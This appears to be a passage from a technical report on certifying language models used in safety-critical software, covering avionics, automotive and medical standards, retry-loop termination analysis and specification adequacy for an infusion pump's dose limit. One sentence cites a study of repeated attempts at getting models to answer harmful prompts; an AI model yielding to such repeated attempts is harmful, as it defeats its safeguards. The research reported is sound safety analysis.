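Dantas and colleagues, who include ESBMC's lead developer, name tool qualification as the biggest of five obstacles to using ESBMC as a verification tool in certified avionics. Qualifying it under DO-330 would require:

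- a document that states what ESBMC is meant to do and where its coverage ends
- a plan for verifying the tool itself
- a process for reporting and resolving its faults
- configuration management, so that developers use only the qualified version.

ESBMC changes quickly. It now accepts programs in nine languages and can use any of six solvers, and each release that changes its capabilities may have to be qualified again. Zietsman describes how DO-330 treats such changes, with the burden of proof always on the manufacturer. A manufacturer can reuse a qualified tool if nothing has changed. If it moves the tool to a new environment, such as a different server, it has to show that the two environments are equivalent. If the tool itself has changed, the manufacturer must analyse the effects and redo any part of the qualification they undermine.

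Dantas and colleagues recommend freezing one configuration of ESBMC, qualifying it, and continuing research on a separate version. AbsInt already does this with its analyser Astrée, and AdaCore with its GNAT Pro compiler. Version A's makers would need only one language and one solver, which would keep the frozen version small. But somebody has to maintain it for as long as the product is in use, possibly decades, and an academic group can't easily promise that. When researchers find a fault in the newer version, somebody also has to check whether the frozen one has it too.

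In version A, the language model does not need such a freeze. The manufacturer can replace it every month, because each new model's code has to pass the same qualified checker. The manufacturer keeps the finished code and its proof, so anyone can run the checker on them again without reproducing the model's attempts. The randomness of language models therefore matters less in version A, although Dantas and colleagues regard it as a structural obstacle in safety-critical work, where regulators require reproducible results.

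### Cars, industrial equipment and medical devices

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, gives a similar result with a shorter procedure. The manufacturer first considers whether a faulty tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one, then how likely other steps are to prevent or catch it. If that likelihood is high, the tool gets the lowest of three *tool confidence levels* and needs no qualification. Version A's model would get the lowest level because the proof checker is likely to catch its errors. The checker might get it too, if a second, independently written checker examined every proof. A separate specification, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), covers AI inside the vehicle, so it is relevant to a car's equivalent of version B.

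For industrial equipment, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, distinguishes three uses of AI:

- inside a safety function, to carry it out
- in control of equipment that a conventional safety function keeps safe
- in the design and development of a safety function.

Version A is an example of AI in development. In version B, the model controls the equipment and the monitor is the conventional safety function that guards it, so the monitor and the fallback need most of the evidence. IEC 61508 reinforces this, because a manufacturer that does not treat an ordinary controller as a safety system cannot claim that it has a dangerous failure less often than once in 100,000 hours, however well it performs. If the manufacturer replaced version B's monitor with a second language model, AI would carry out the safety function itself, which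 is far harder to justify.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report and sets no requirements. It notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it.

The main software standard for the pump itself is IEC 62304, which sorts medical software into three classes by the harm it could cause. The dose limit would be in the highest class, because a failure could contribute to a death. The manufacturer would have to document its requirements, architecture and detailed design, and verify each unit of code. But IEC 62304 has no counterpart to DO-330's table. Evidence about tools comes under ISO 13485, the quality management standard for medical devices, which requires manufacturers to validate the software they use in their own processes in proportion to its risk. This is close to EASA's principle, but ISO 13485 has no levels that a manufacturer or an auditor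 could use to judge how much evidence about a proof checker is enough.

Version B's model would probably count as *software of unknown provenance*, meaning software that was not developed for the device or that lacks adequate development records. IEC 62304 requires the manufacturer to specify what it needs from such software and to review the supplier's published list of known faults. This review suits an operating system, whose supplier can list and fix individual bugs. A language model's tendency to propose a wrong rate now and then is different, because no supplier could list every set of readings that triggers it.

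### Where the drafts stood in December 2026

EASA published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It wrote them in response to the EU AI Act and says they should maintain the current level of safety. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. EASA had also yet to publish a second proposal, which will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

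The proposed rules do not yet cover language models. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they cover supervised and unsupervised machine learning, and that EASA will extend them to generative AI later. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary for drone operators, lists several exclusions, including systems whose failure could be catastrophic, systems that continue to learn in use, and AI verification tools without independent human checks. The last exclusion would rule out using a language model as the only judge of another model's output.

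EASA's *Concept Paper*, which is guidance rather than a rule, goes further. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 in June and took comments until 12 August. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that may operate with no person present. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the paper's opening chapters, the new issue explicitly includes large language models and would allow off-the-shelf ones under strict limits on how critical their function is.

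The essay also describes a proposal to credit systems for the harm they prevent, which certification has traditionally ignored. If an AI system demonstrably made operations safer overall, EASA could lower the assurance level required of that system by one step, though never where failure would be catastrophic. A similar rule for medical devices could help version B if it kept more patients at a safe blood pressure than nurses do.

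EASA is working separately on AI-based tools, which matters more for version A. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, places this work in a phase that runs until 2027.

EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation, and SAE International, its US partner, are writing a joint standard for machine learning called ED-324 or ARP6983. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft, with publication due on 31 December 2026 and a supporting report in June 2027. SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave an earlier target of June 2026 and reported about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. The presentation limits the first issue to supervised models that do not change in use, at level C or below. It does not mention language models, which would hardly fit because developers train them mostly on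 unlabelled text and then often with reinforcement learning. The dose limit, at level B, would also be too critical for the first issue.

The successor to TR 5469, a three-part specification called TS 22440, is also a draft. The comment period for its examples, in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed on 11 April 2026. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* gives the scope of the guidance part. The scope keeps the three uses of AI but adds verification to design and development, so it would cover a language model that checks safety software. The guidance would apply to all types of AI, including language models, although the scope does not name them, and would give specific detail on machine learning. Slides from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, mention an appendix to the draft on classifying and qualifying AI tools. This appendix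 could give version A's makers some of the guidance that IEC 62304 lacks.

The EU AI Act adds legal duties for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. These were due to apply from August 2026 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Council of the EU gave final approval to amended rules that move these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Version B's makers should plan for the 2028 date. The duties probably would not apply to Version A, because the pump would contain ordinary code and no AI system. In aviation, the Act works mainly through EASA's own rules.

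### Standards written for deterministic software

Many engineers doubt that standards such as DO-178C can be extended to cover machine learning. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer give several reasons in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The existing standards assume that engineers specify behaviour in advance, whereas a trained model's behaviour comes from data. Engineers cannot trace the model's internal numbers to requirements. Structural coverage also loses its meaning, because every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100 percent. In the dose-limit code, by contrast, full coverage at least shows that somebody tested both outcomes of the comparison.

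This objection is right about version B's model but does not apply to the code installed in version A, which is ordinary deterministic software with a contract, a proof and only two lines to trace. DO-178C sets the same objectives for that code whether a person or a model wrote it.

Regulators largely accept the objection where a trained model runs in the product. They have responded by asking for new kinds of evidence and keeping machine learning out of the most critical functions until that evidence is good enough. As Bezzecchi and colleagues explain, EASA wants *learning assurance*, which covers the training data, the training process and how well the model handles inputs it has never seen. EASA will not initially accept learned components at levels A or B. It also does not automatically lower its requirements for a learned component that is a small part of a larger system. Supporters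 of containment would therefore have to persuade EASA that a monitor justifies requiring less evidence about the model.

EASA also considers how much authority an AI system has. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA describes this as an alternative to treating AI as a simple software update. On EASA's scale, a model that only advised the nurse would be level 1. Version B changes the rate by itself, so it would be level 2 if a nurse supervised it closely, and perhaps level 3 if the nurse came only when called. EASA warned the Asia-Pacific authorities that putting a person in the loop is not enough, since people may trust a system too much or too little.

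The FAA prefers to learn from individual applications. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for Recommended Cruise Level, a small neural network that suggests altitudes to pilots. Collins submitted the network's design and operating domain, a description of its training data and process, and test results. The function is at level D and the pilot makes every decision, so the case offers limited guidance for a pump that adjusts a drug by itself.

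The two regulators also differ over what to examine, which could matter a great deal for language models. Learning assurance requires detailed records of the training data, and a pump manufacturer that licenses a model from another company is unlikely to get them. The FAA worries that ED-324 focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. It expects applicants to set requirements for properties such as expected error and sensitivity to small changes in the input, then to show that the deployed system meets them. The manufacturer could measure those two properties without seeing the training data. But the FAA also expects the data used to develop a model to cover all valid inputs, which the manufacturer could not easily show for a licensed language model.

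### Evidence by use of the model

| Use of the model | Applicable standard | Evidence demanded | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes code that an independent checker fully verifies (version A) | IEC 62304 and ISO 13485 for the pump; DO-178C, DO-333 and DO-330 in aviation; ISO 26262 in cars | Traceable requirements, a proof with justified assumptions, tests on the real hardware, and qualification or validation of the checker where others rely on it | IEC 62304 has no tool qualification levels, and DO-330's levels do not allow for a model that retries until the checker accepts |
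| Writes code that nobody fully verifies | DO-330 in aviation; ISO 26262 in cars; ISO 13485 for medical devices | Qualification or validation of the model itself | Engineers cannot trace a model's internal numbers to requirements |
| Judges another model's output during development | TS 22440, still a draft | Independent human checks, under EASA's proposed rules | No final standard explains how to qualify a language model as a verifier |
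| Proposes actions that a conventional monitor checks (version B) | IEC 62304 for the pump, with TR 5469 as guidance; the EU AI Act from August 2028 | Full evidence for the monitor and fallback; stated requirements and a review of known faults for the model | Regulators have not settled how far a monitor reduces the evidence needed about the model |
| Carries out a safety function itself | No final standard written for language models | Learning assurance, in EASA's approach | EASA does not initially accept learned components at levels A or B, and ED-324 stops at level C |

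## Whether the propose-and-check loop finishes in predictable time

A manufacturer could gather all of this evidence and still not know whether or when the pump will get an answer. A monitor that rejected every proposal would be sound, but the pump would always run on its fallback. A late or missing answer doesn't violate a soundness guarantee, but supporters of containment have to plan for it, and people who measure the whole system may count it as a failure.

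### Four stages and a waiting time

Dantas and colleagues address this question with a theorem about a loop with four stages: writing code, compiling it, finding loop invariants and solving the final formula. The theorem assumes that every attempt at every stage succeeds with the same probability, δ. The loop moves to the next stage after a success and retries the same stage after a failure. This is an *absorbing Markov chain*. It is Markov because the next step depends only on the current stage, and absorbing because the loop never leaves the final, verified state.

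The result takes only a few lines to derive. Let *M* be the number of attempts at one stage. *M* equals *m* if the first *m* − 1 attempts fail and the next succeeds, so

P(*M* = *m*) = (1 − δ)^(*m* − 1) · δ.

This is the *geometric distribution*. To find its mean *E*, note that the loop always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − δ it is then back where it started:

*E* = 1 + (1 − δ) · *E*, so *E* = 1/δ.

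Four stages in a row therefore take 4/δ steps on average, or eight steps if δ is 0.5.

The whole run, *T*, takes more than *k* steps exactly when the first *k* steps include at most three successes:

P(*T* > *k*) = Σ C(*k*, *j*) · δ^*j* · (1 − δ)^(*k* − *j*), summed over *j* = 0, 1, 2, 3,

where C(*k*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* of the *k* steps. As *k* grows, this probability falls towards zero roughly exponentially. If δ is above zero, the loop finishes with probability 1, and very long runs are very rare.

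Dantas and colleagues call values of δ below 0.3 "marginal" and say that a loop in this range needs strict time limits. They call values from 0.3 to 0.6 "practical" and values above 0.6 "high-performance", and they recommend the high-performance range for safety-critical systems. These boundaries are rules of thumb, because the standard deviation of the number of steps, 2√(1 − δ)/δ, falls smoothly as δ rises.

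| δ | Region | 4/δ | Mean in simulation | 99th percentile in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Marginal | 40.0 | 39.9 | 97 |
| 0.3 | Practical | 13.3 | 13.3 | 30 |
| 0.5 | Practical | 8.0 | 8.0 | 17 |
| 0.7 | High-performance | 5.7 | 5.7 | 11 |
| 0.9 | High-performance | 4.4 | 4.4 | 7 |

The figure 4/δ is an average number of steps, although the paper's title calls it a bound. At δ = 0.1, the average is 40 steps, and about 42 percent of runs take more than that.

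### 90,000 trials without a language model

The simulation ran 10,000 trials at each of nine values of δ, from 0.1 to 0.9. Every trial finished within the limit of 1,000 steps, and the mean number of steps at each value was within 0.6 percent of 4/δ. But in each trial, a program only added four random numbers drawn from the geometric distribution, without using a language model or verifier. All 90,000 trials took about a tenth of a second of processor time.

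The trials would have matched the formula even if no real language model behaved this way, so they are not evidence about real systems. Dantas and colleagues also report that the results fit a process with four independent stages. That fit was bound to happen because the program added four independent numbers. They acknowledge that the experiments use modelled behaviour and leave tests with real models to future work.

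Two of the paper's other formulas are wrong. One is its "exact" mean number of steps, 4/δ − 3. At δ = 0.9 this gives 1.4 steps, but four stages need at least four, and the mean in the paper's own simulations was 4.4.

The other mistake could mislead someone setting a time limit. The paper states that the chance of needing more than *k* steps is at most α(1 − δ)^*k*, where α doesn't depend on *k*. At δ = 0.1, α is at most about 40 by the paper's definition, so at most 0.16 percent of runs should need more than 96 steps. The sum above gives 1.07 percent, which agrees with the simulated 99th percentile of 97. The stated bound omits a factor that grows with the cube of *k*, and an engineer who relied on it for a 96-step limit would expect less than a sixth of the actual overruns.

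### Tasks and stages that differ

The stages of a real loop are unlikely to be equally hard. Suppose the four success rates are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5. Using their average, 0.6, as δ in the formula 4/δ gives a mean of 6.7 steps, but the mean waiting times for the four stages add up to 9.4. Engineers can easily correct this by measuring each stage's success rate and adding up 1/δ for each stage. If δ is the rate for the hardest stage, 4/δ is an upper limit on the mean, in this case 20 steps.

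Differences between tasks make it even harder to predict when the loop will finish. Dantas and colleagues list published values of δ between 0.36 and 0.88, but these are benchmark averages, so they don't show how δ varies from task to task.

Suppose half the tasks have δ = 0.9 and the other half have δ = 0.1. The average δ is 0.5, which predicts a mean of 8 steps. The true mean is

½ · (4/0.9) + ½ · (4/0.1) = 22.2 steps.

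The error is even larger for time limits. At δ = 0.5, only 1 percent of runs should need more than 17 steps. With this mixture, a 17-step limit would stop 92 percent of the hard tasks before they finished, which is 46 percent of all tasks.

The mean number of attempts can be infinite even when no task is impossible. Consider a loop with one stage and tasks whose δ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. After *k* attempts, the share of unfinished tasks is 1/(*k* + 1). Reducing that share to 1 percent takes 99 attempts, and reducing it to 0.1 percent takes 999. If every task had a δ of 0.5, 7 and 10 attempts would be enough. A task takes 1/δ attempts on average, and the mean of 1/δ across tasks is infinite because a few extremely hard tasks dominate it.

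Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, which studied repeated independent attempts at 128 mathematics problems and at getting models to answer 159 harmful prompts. The failure rate for each problem or prompt fell exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average across tasks usually fell only as a power of that number, which is far slower. They proved that this slower decline requires a particular concentration of tasks with success rates close to zero. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) had derived a similar decline by assuming that task difficulty follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1.

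For some tasks δ is zero. Suppose an engineer adds a line to version A's contract requiring a rate of at least 1 millilitre per hour. No code could satisfy both this line and the ceiling, because for a 1-kilogram patient and a concentration of 1,000, the only whole-number rate under the ceiling is zero. The loop would run until somebody stopped it, however good the model was. It would also never finish if correct code existed but the solver timed out on every version of it. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that δ is above zero, and nothing in the loop shows whether that holds for a new task.

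### Retries that depend on earlier attempts

The theorem also needs δ to stay constant through all the retries. Suppose a single-stage loop succeeds with probability 0.5 on the first attempt, 0.25 on the second and 0.125 on the third, with the chance halving each time. Every attempt could succeed, but the chance that all of them fail is

(1 − 0.5) · (1 − 0.25) · (1 − 0.125) · … ≈ 0.29.

So 29 percent of runs would never finish. With four such stages, only about 26 percent of runs would reach the end.

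In *The Debugging Decay Index*, Adnan and Kuhn (2025) gave 18 language models short programming problems, used tests as the verifier, and let the models repair code that failed. Most models lost 60 to 80 percent of their debugging effectiveness within two or three attempts. *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (2025) reports a similar exponential decline, with GPT-4 gaining almost nothing by its third attempt.

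Such a decline could occur even if δ were constant within each task, because the easy tasks finish first and the remaining ones are harder. Restarts help to separate this explanation from a fall in δ within a task, because clearing the history would change nothing if attempts were independent. Adnan and Kuhn tested restarts on nine models, keeping the total at six attempts. Each model solved more problems with at least one of the two restart times they tried. Llama 3.1 8B improved most, from 73 to 82 percent. Picking the better of two times exaggerates the benefit, and these are small or old models, but the larger gains suggest that a failed attempt can make the next one worse.

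Repeated refinement can also fail to fix a poor first draft. In *Prover Agent* (2025), when refinement began from only a few initial drafts, the success rate was still low after 100 refinements. Starting a new proof every time brought no further gains after about 80 samples.

A model may also repeat mistakes simply because it doesn't know the verifier well. Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, asked models to write the annotations that the verifier needed to check 303 C functions. Only 31.4 percent of the results passed. In a sample of failures, 94 percent of the errors came from poor knowledge of the verifier, such as its syntax or its rules about memory. They didn't test retries, but a model that doesn't know a rule will probably break it again unless the error message explains it.

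Some researchers design the loop to ignore earlier attempts. In *Compile to Compress* (2026), each repair depends only on the current failed proof and the checker's feedback, so the process is a Markov chain. The state of that chain is the failed proof, and some failed proofs are much easier to repair than others, so knowing only that a loop has reached the solving stage isn't enough to determine its chance of success.

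Real loops also return to earlier stages. If the solver finds a division by zero in the pump's code, the model has to change the code, which must then compile again. Suppose every failure at the fourth stage sends the work back to the first. Each pass then takes 3/δ + 1 steps on average, and the loop needs 1/δ passes, so the mean is

3/δ² + 1/δ.

At δ = 0.5 this is 14 steps instead of 8. At δ = 0.1 it is 310 instead of 40.

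*Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) notes that repairs can make a proof worse and that the damage can accumulate over many rounds. Its method keeps the best proof so far and replaces it only if a language model rates the new one as more promising. The proof then gets worse less often, although the model can make mistakes.

### Attempt counts from real loops

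Several projects have published success rates after different numbers of attempts. If every attempt at every task had the same probability δ of success, the share of tasks finished after *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − δ)^*k*, so the success rate after one attempt would determine all the later rates.

*The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (2026) describes a loop that translates mathematical statements into Lean and retries if Lean reports an error. *ATLAS* (2026) describes a loop that turns machine code back into a compiler's intermediate language. In *AxDafny* (2026), Breen, Letson and colleagues tested an agent that writes programs and proofs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. In one test the agent only had to restore missing proof hints, and in another it also had to write programs that solve competition problems.

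| Loop | First attempt | Attempts | Constant δ would give | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Signal-Coverage Matrix*, statements that Lean accepts | 50.5% | 4 | 94.0% | 75.3% |
| *ATLAS*, programs that run correctly | 56.9% | 6 | 99.4% | 94.5% |
| Breen and colleagues, missing proof hints | 68.5% | up to 20 | almost 100% | 92.7% |
| Breen and colleagues, medium competition problems | 14% | up to 20 | 95% | 52% |
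| Breen and colleagues, hard competition problems | 4% | up to 20 | 56% | 28% |

The comparison is rough for Breen and colleagues' results because their first-attempt figures come from models working without the agent. But every measured result is below the prediction, and the gap is large for harder tasks. In *The Signal-Coverage Matrix*, the success rate among statements still unfinished fell from 51 percent on the first attempt to 43, 10 and then 2 percent on the next three. A manufacturer that fitted δ to the first two attempts would badly underestimate the number of tasks that never finish.

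Some models benefit more from retries than others. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 77 textbook algorithms with up to 15 rounds of repair. Gemini 3 Flash nearly tripled its pass rate in Dafny and was still improving in late rounds, yet 44 percent of its programs never passed the verifier. GPT-OSS-120B stopped improving after about three rounds, and repairing its earlier attempts was no better than starting new ones for the same number of generated answers. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which most verified programs passed on the first attempt and successful repairs were rare.

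Other loops benefit from more rounds of repair. In *OProver* (2026), with the total number of attempts fixed, longer chains of repair kept improving results up to 16 rounds on most benchmarks. On the hardest benchmark, chains of about eight rounds worked best, and it was better to use the remaining attempts to start new chains.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that a loop can be predictable. In *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*, they describe a loop they built for safety-critical Java programs with Claude Opus 4.8 and three different verifiers. They used it on controllers for a ground robot, an underwater vehicle and a robot that finds chemical leaks. None of 30 single attempts passed all the checks. With feedback, all 15 runs passed, 12 on the second attempt and three on the third.

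This distribution is much narrower than the theorem suggests. The mean was 2.2 attempts, and a geometric distribution with that mean would have about 45 percent of runs passing on the first attempt and some needing six or more. Here the chance of success rose from zero on the first attempt to 80 percent on the second. The feedback explains much of this. All ten single attempts at the ground robot contained the same clash with a reserved word. Blind retries would probably have repeated it, but the model could fix it when given a specific error message. When the researchers hid the verifiers' results and showed the model only earlier checks, such as compiler errors, all 15 runs ended with code that failed verification.

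The repairs also never broke a check that had already passed. But 15 runs on three systems are too few to show how often the loop would get stuck on a rare task. The median was two attempts for each of the three systems, which had between 23 and 81 requirements, but attempts may increase with size in other software. In *Library-Aware Doubles and Iterative Repair for Large Language Model-Generated Unit Tests* (2026), which concerns tests for firmware, the median rose from 2 for small builds to 9.5 for large ones in one configuration.

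Published averages often leave out tasks that never finish. *SkillForge* (2026) describes a loop limited to five attempts and reports the average number of attempts for successful cases only. Such an average can be misleading. In a single-stage loop with δ = 0.1 and a limit of five, successful runs would average 2.8 attempts, even though the mean without the limit would be 10 and 59 percent of tasks would remain unfinished. *MathForm* (2026) reports that 69 percent of its accepted translations came from the first round, 20 percent from the second and 11 percent from the third. The loop discarded anything that failed all three rounds, so these shares don't show how often it failed to finish.

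Stronger models will finish more of these tasks, but the remaining tasks could still differ as widely as before.

### Steps are not seconds

Doctors and nurses care how many minutes the loop takes, and the number of attempts is a poor measure of that because attempts can vary greatly in length. In Wei and colleagues' runs with exactly two attempts, checking took between 1.6 and 14.5 minutes, not counting the time the model spent writing code. The difference came from one proof about whether the controller could get stuck. The proof took seconds when it succeeded, but when it failed, the proof tool searched until close to its time limit, adding 10 minutes or more.

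A shorter limit on each proof would have saved most of that time. But a correct program whose proof took longer than the limit would then fail the check, so version A's manufacturer has to weigh shorter delays against more false rejections.

In version B, the monitor's two calculations take almost no time, and the delay comes from the language model and the network. There is only one stage, so the theorem would give 1/δ attempts instead of 4/δ. Suppose the monitor accepts 90 percent of proposals. An attempt takes two seconds 90 percent of the time and six seconds otherwise, averaging 2.4 seconds. If all attempts are independent, getting an accepted proposal takes 2.7 seconds on average, and 0.15 percent of decisions miss the ten-second deadline.

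Suppose instead that the network is slow for the whole decision, so its attempts take either two seconds each or six seconds each. Slow decisions still make up 10 percent of the total, and the average time is still 2.7 seconds. But a slow decision leaves time for only one attempt, and about 1 percent of all decisions miss the deadline. At twelve decisions an hour, the pump would fall back about three times a day instead of once every two days or so.

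### A percentile, a cut-off and a fallback

To show that the loop meets a deadline, the manufacturer therefore needs a high percentile of the time to acceptance, measured on the whole system. If it wants no more than one decision in 1,000 to end in the fallback, the 99.9th percentile has to be within ten seconds. A mean of 2.7 seconds or a 95th percentile of seven seconds doesn't establish that.

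A clock in the trusted base guarantees that the loop ends by cutting it off after ten seconds. This requires no theorem or good model. The cut-off can't guarantee an accepted proposal, so the fallback has to be safe whenever the cut-off is reached. The manufacturer should forecast how often that will happen, and for which patients.

For version A, a cut-off mainly saves money. After a set number of failures, the loop could restart with an empty history or pass the task to an engineer, who might notice that the contract cannot be satisfied.

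Dantas and colleagues suggest a similar safeguard, a monitor that would track the recent success rate and, if it fell below 0.3, clear the model's context or make its output more random. Restarts helped in Adnan and Kuhn's experiments, which gives this some support, but a success rate estimated from few attempts is unreliable. If the true rate were 0.2, ten independent attempts would include three or more successes about a third of the time, and the monitor would not intervene. Using more attempts would make the estimate more accurate but slower to reflect a change.

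### Data that would settle the question

To test the theorem properly, researchers would need the result and duration of every attempt at every stage, including runs that never finished. They would also need to run each task many times with the same model and software. If the theorem's assumptions hold for a task, its success rate at each stage will be the same on the fifth attempt as on the first, no matter how the earlier attempts failed. If the rate falls on later attempts, researchers could compare runs that continue against runs that restart at random points to see how much the earlier attempts contribute to the fall.

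A run stopped after 20 attempts without success should stay in the data as one that needed more than 20. Medical researchers treat patients who are still alive when a study ends in the same way, and their standard methods, called *survival analysis*, would work here too. An analyst would estimate the chance of success at each attempt by dividing the number of runs that succeeded on that attempt by the number that reached it.

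The manufacturer of version B could collect much of this before treating anyone by replaying recorded blood pressure readings through the model, the monitor and a real hospital network. If decisions were independent, about 3,000 decisions in a row without a late answer would show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 miss the deadline. But network problems tend to affect many decisions at once, so the replay would have to cover many separate days, including the busiest ones.

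## Whether passing the check means meeting the requirement

A loop that always finishes in time can still deliver code that satisfies its contract but harms a patient. This can happen because a sound verifier doesn't establish adequacy, the premise that anything satisfying the specification meets the requirement. Supporters of proofs think engineers can make this premise true by writing and reviewing specifications carefully. Those who prefer to measure the whole system are less confident, because a verifier can't detect a requirement missing from the contract. Containment has the same weakness because a monitor's rules are also a specification.

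### Three contracts for the dose limit

Suppose the makers of version A ask a language model to write the contract as well as the code. Here are three contracts it might produce, all with the same precondition as before:

```
Empty          (no postcondition)

Ceiling only   ensures   r * c <= 30 * w

Full           ensures   0 <= r <= q
               ensures   r * c <= 30 * w
               ensures   r == q   or   (r + 1) * c > 30 * w
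```

The ceiling-only contract is a direct translation of "the dose must stay at or below the ceiling", which is how an engineer might well describe the function. The table shows which programs a sound verifier could accept under each contract.

| Program | What the patient receives | Empty | Ceiling only | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return q;` | Whatever rate the nurse enters, with no limit | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
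| `return 0;` | No drug | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| `return (30 * w) / c;` | The highest permitted rate, whatever the nurse enters | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| The lower of `q` and `(30 * w) / c` | The right rate | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

Under the empty contract, the verifier proves that the program can't divide by zero or run forever, but it proves nothing about the rate. The ceiling-only contract permits a dangerous mistake. If a nurse requests 20 millilitres per hour for a 70-kilogram patient at a concentration of 16, the third program runs the pump at 131 millilitres per hour, more than six times the requested rate. The full contract permits exactly one rate for each combination of inputs, so no program that returns a wrong rate can pass.

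Preconditions can be wrong too. If the contract required a weight of at least 40 kilograms, the proof wouldn't cover small children, and the code could do anything when a nurse entered a lower weight. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives an example in which both the precondition and the postcondition were faulty. A language model wrote a contract for a routine that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters unchanged. The verifier accepted the code without errors, even though the postcondition allowed the routine to turn a lowercase letter into any capital and the precondition excluded characters such as "+", which the routine handles correctly.

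### Accepted programs with little to prove

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) separate three questions that a single "verified" figure combines: whether the verifier accepted the program, whether the proof refers to a separately written specification, and whether that specification captures the requirement. They answer the second automatically by checking whether at least one postcondition names a rule defined in a separate specification file.

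Claude Opus 4.7 followed a published method in which a model writes a program in Dafny, which then verifies the program and translates it into Python. The model made ten attempts at each problem in three sets of programming exercises.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs attempted | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
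| Share of accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Share of accepted programs with a postcondition tied to a separate specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

About nine in ten accepted programs therefore had an empty contract, largely because the example program in the method's prompt has no postcondition. Its expected results are in statements that Dafny assumes during verification and tests only when the program runs. Most of the programs were still correct, and 92.6 percent of the HumanEval attempts passed the benchmark's usual tests. But only 1,270 attempts passed stricter tests, so at least 355 of the 1,625 accepted programs, more than a fifth, failed them.

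Vempaty and colleagues warn that a missing reference does not prove that a specification is empty. The full dose-limit contract would fail their check if an engineer wrote it next to the code instead of in a separate file, while a separately defined rule that is always true would pass. The 1.9 percent figure therefore doesn't measure the share of meaningful proofs. The 5.3 percent figure is easier to interpret, because a program without a postcondition has no proof about its results. Both figures come from one model following one prompt, and the researchers didn't separate the model's effect from the prompt's.

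Their other experiment used VCG, their own system, which requires every proof to refer to a separate specification and produces programs in Rust. On one benchmark, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5 percent) failed hidden tests, and on another, 229 of 1,545 (14.8 percent) did. Vempaty and colleagues didn't trace individual failures to a cause. A wrong specification is the obvious explanation, but they point out that the translation into Rust, the testing software or the tests themselves could also have caused failures.

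A correct program can also have a poor specification. On the second benchmark, 1,316 verified programs passed the tests, but only 535 of them also passed checks on the specification itself, which included trying it on right and wrong outputs. This would matter to a pump manufacturer that replaces its model every month, since a poor specification that accompanies correct code today might accept faulty code from the next model.

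### Errors in specifications that people wrote

People make these mistakes too. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems with human-written reference specifications in Lean. A model must write its own specification from an English description and prove it equivalent to the reference, then write a program and prove that it satisfies the reference. They gave these tasks to agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. An agent could also report that a task was impossible if it gave an argument or a counterexample.

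The audit found errors in 80 of the 161 references, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. For 13 more problems, the model's specification and the reference were different but defensible readings of the description. English descriptions are often ambiguous. For example, one in CLEVER requires dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy but doesn't specify whether a single-digit month is acceptable.

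Of the 80 flawed references, 48 contained a slip in expressing the idea in Lean. The most common slip, found in 15 references, was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". An engineer who wrote "the weight is at most 300 and the dose is below the ceiling" would have a contract that no code could satisfy for a weight of 301. In another 12, missing parentheses changed the meaning. Apart from such slips, 21 references reflected a misreading of the description, and others left out a constraint or a special case.

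A misplaced condition can make a specification almost worthless. *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that CLEVER's reference specification for the area of a triangle constrains the result only when the base is zero. For a base of 2 and a height of 3, it accepts an area of 999.

Proving programs correct didn't reliably expose such errors. Claude produced programs with valid proofs for 34 of the 81 flawed entries, counting one problem whose fault lay in a supporting definition. It did so for 13 of the 17 entries whose flaw weakened the specification, because a weak specification is easier to satisfy. Comparing the reference with a separately written specification exposed most of the flaws.

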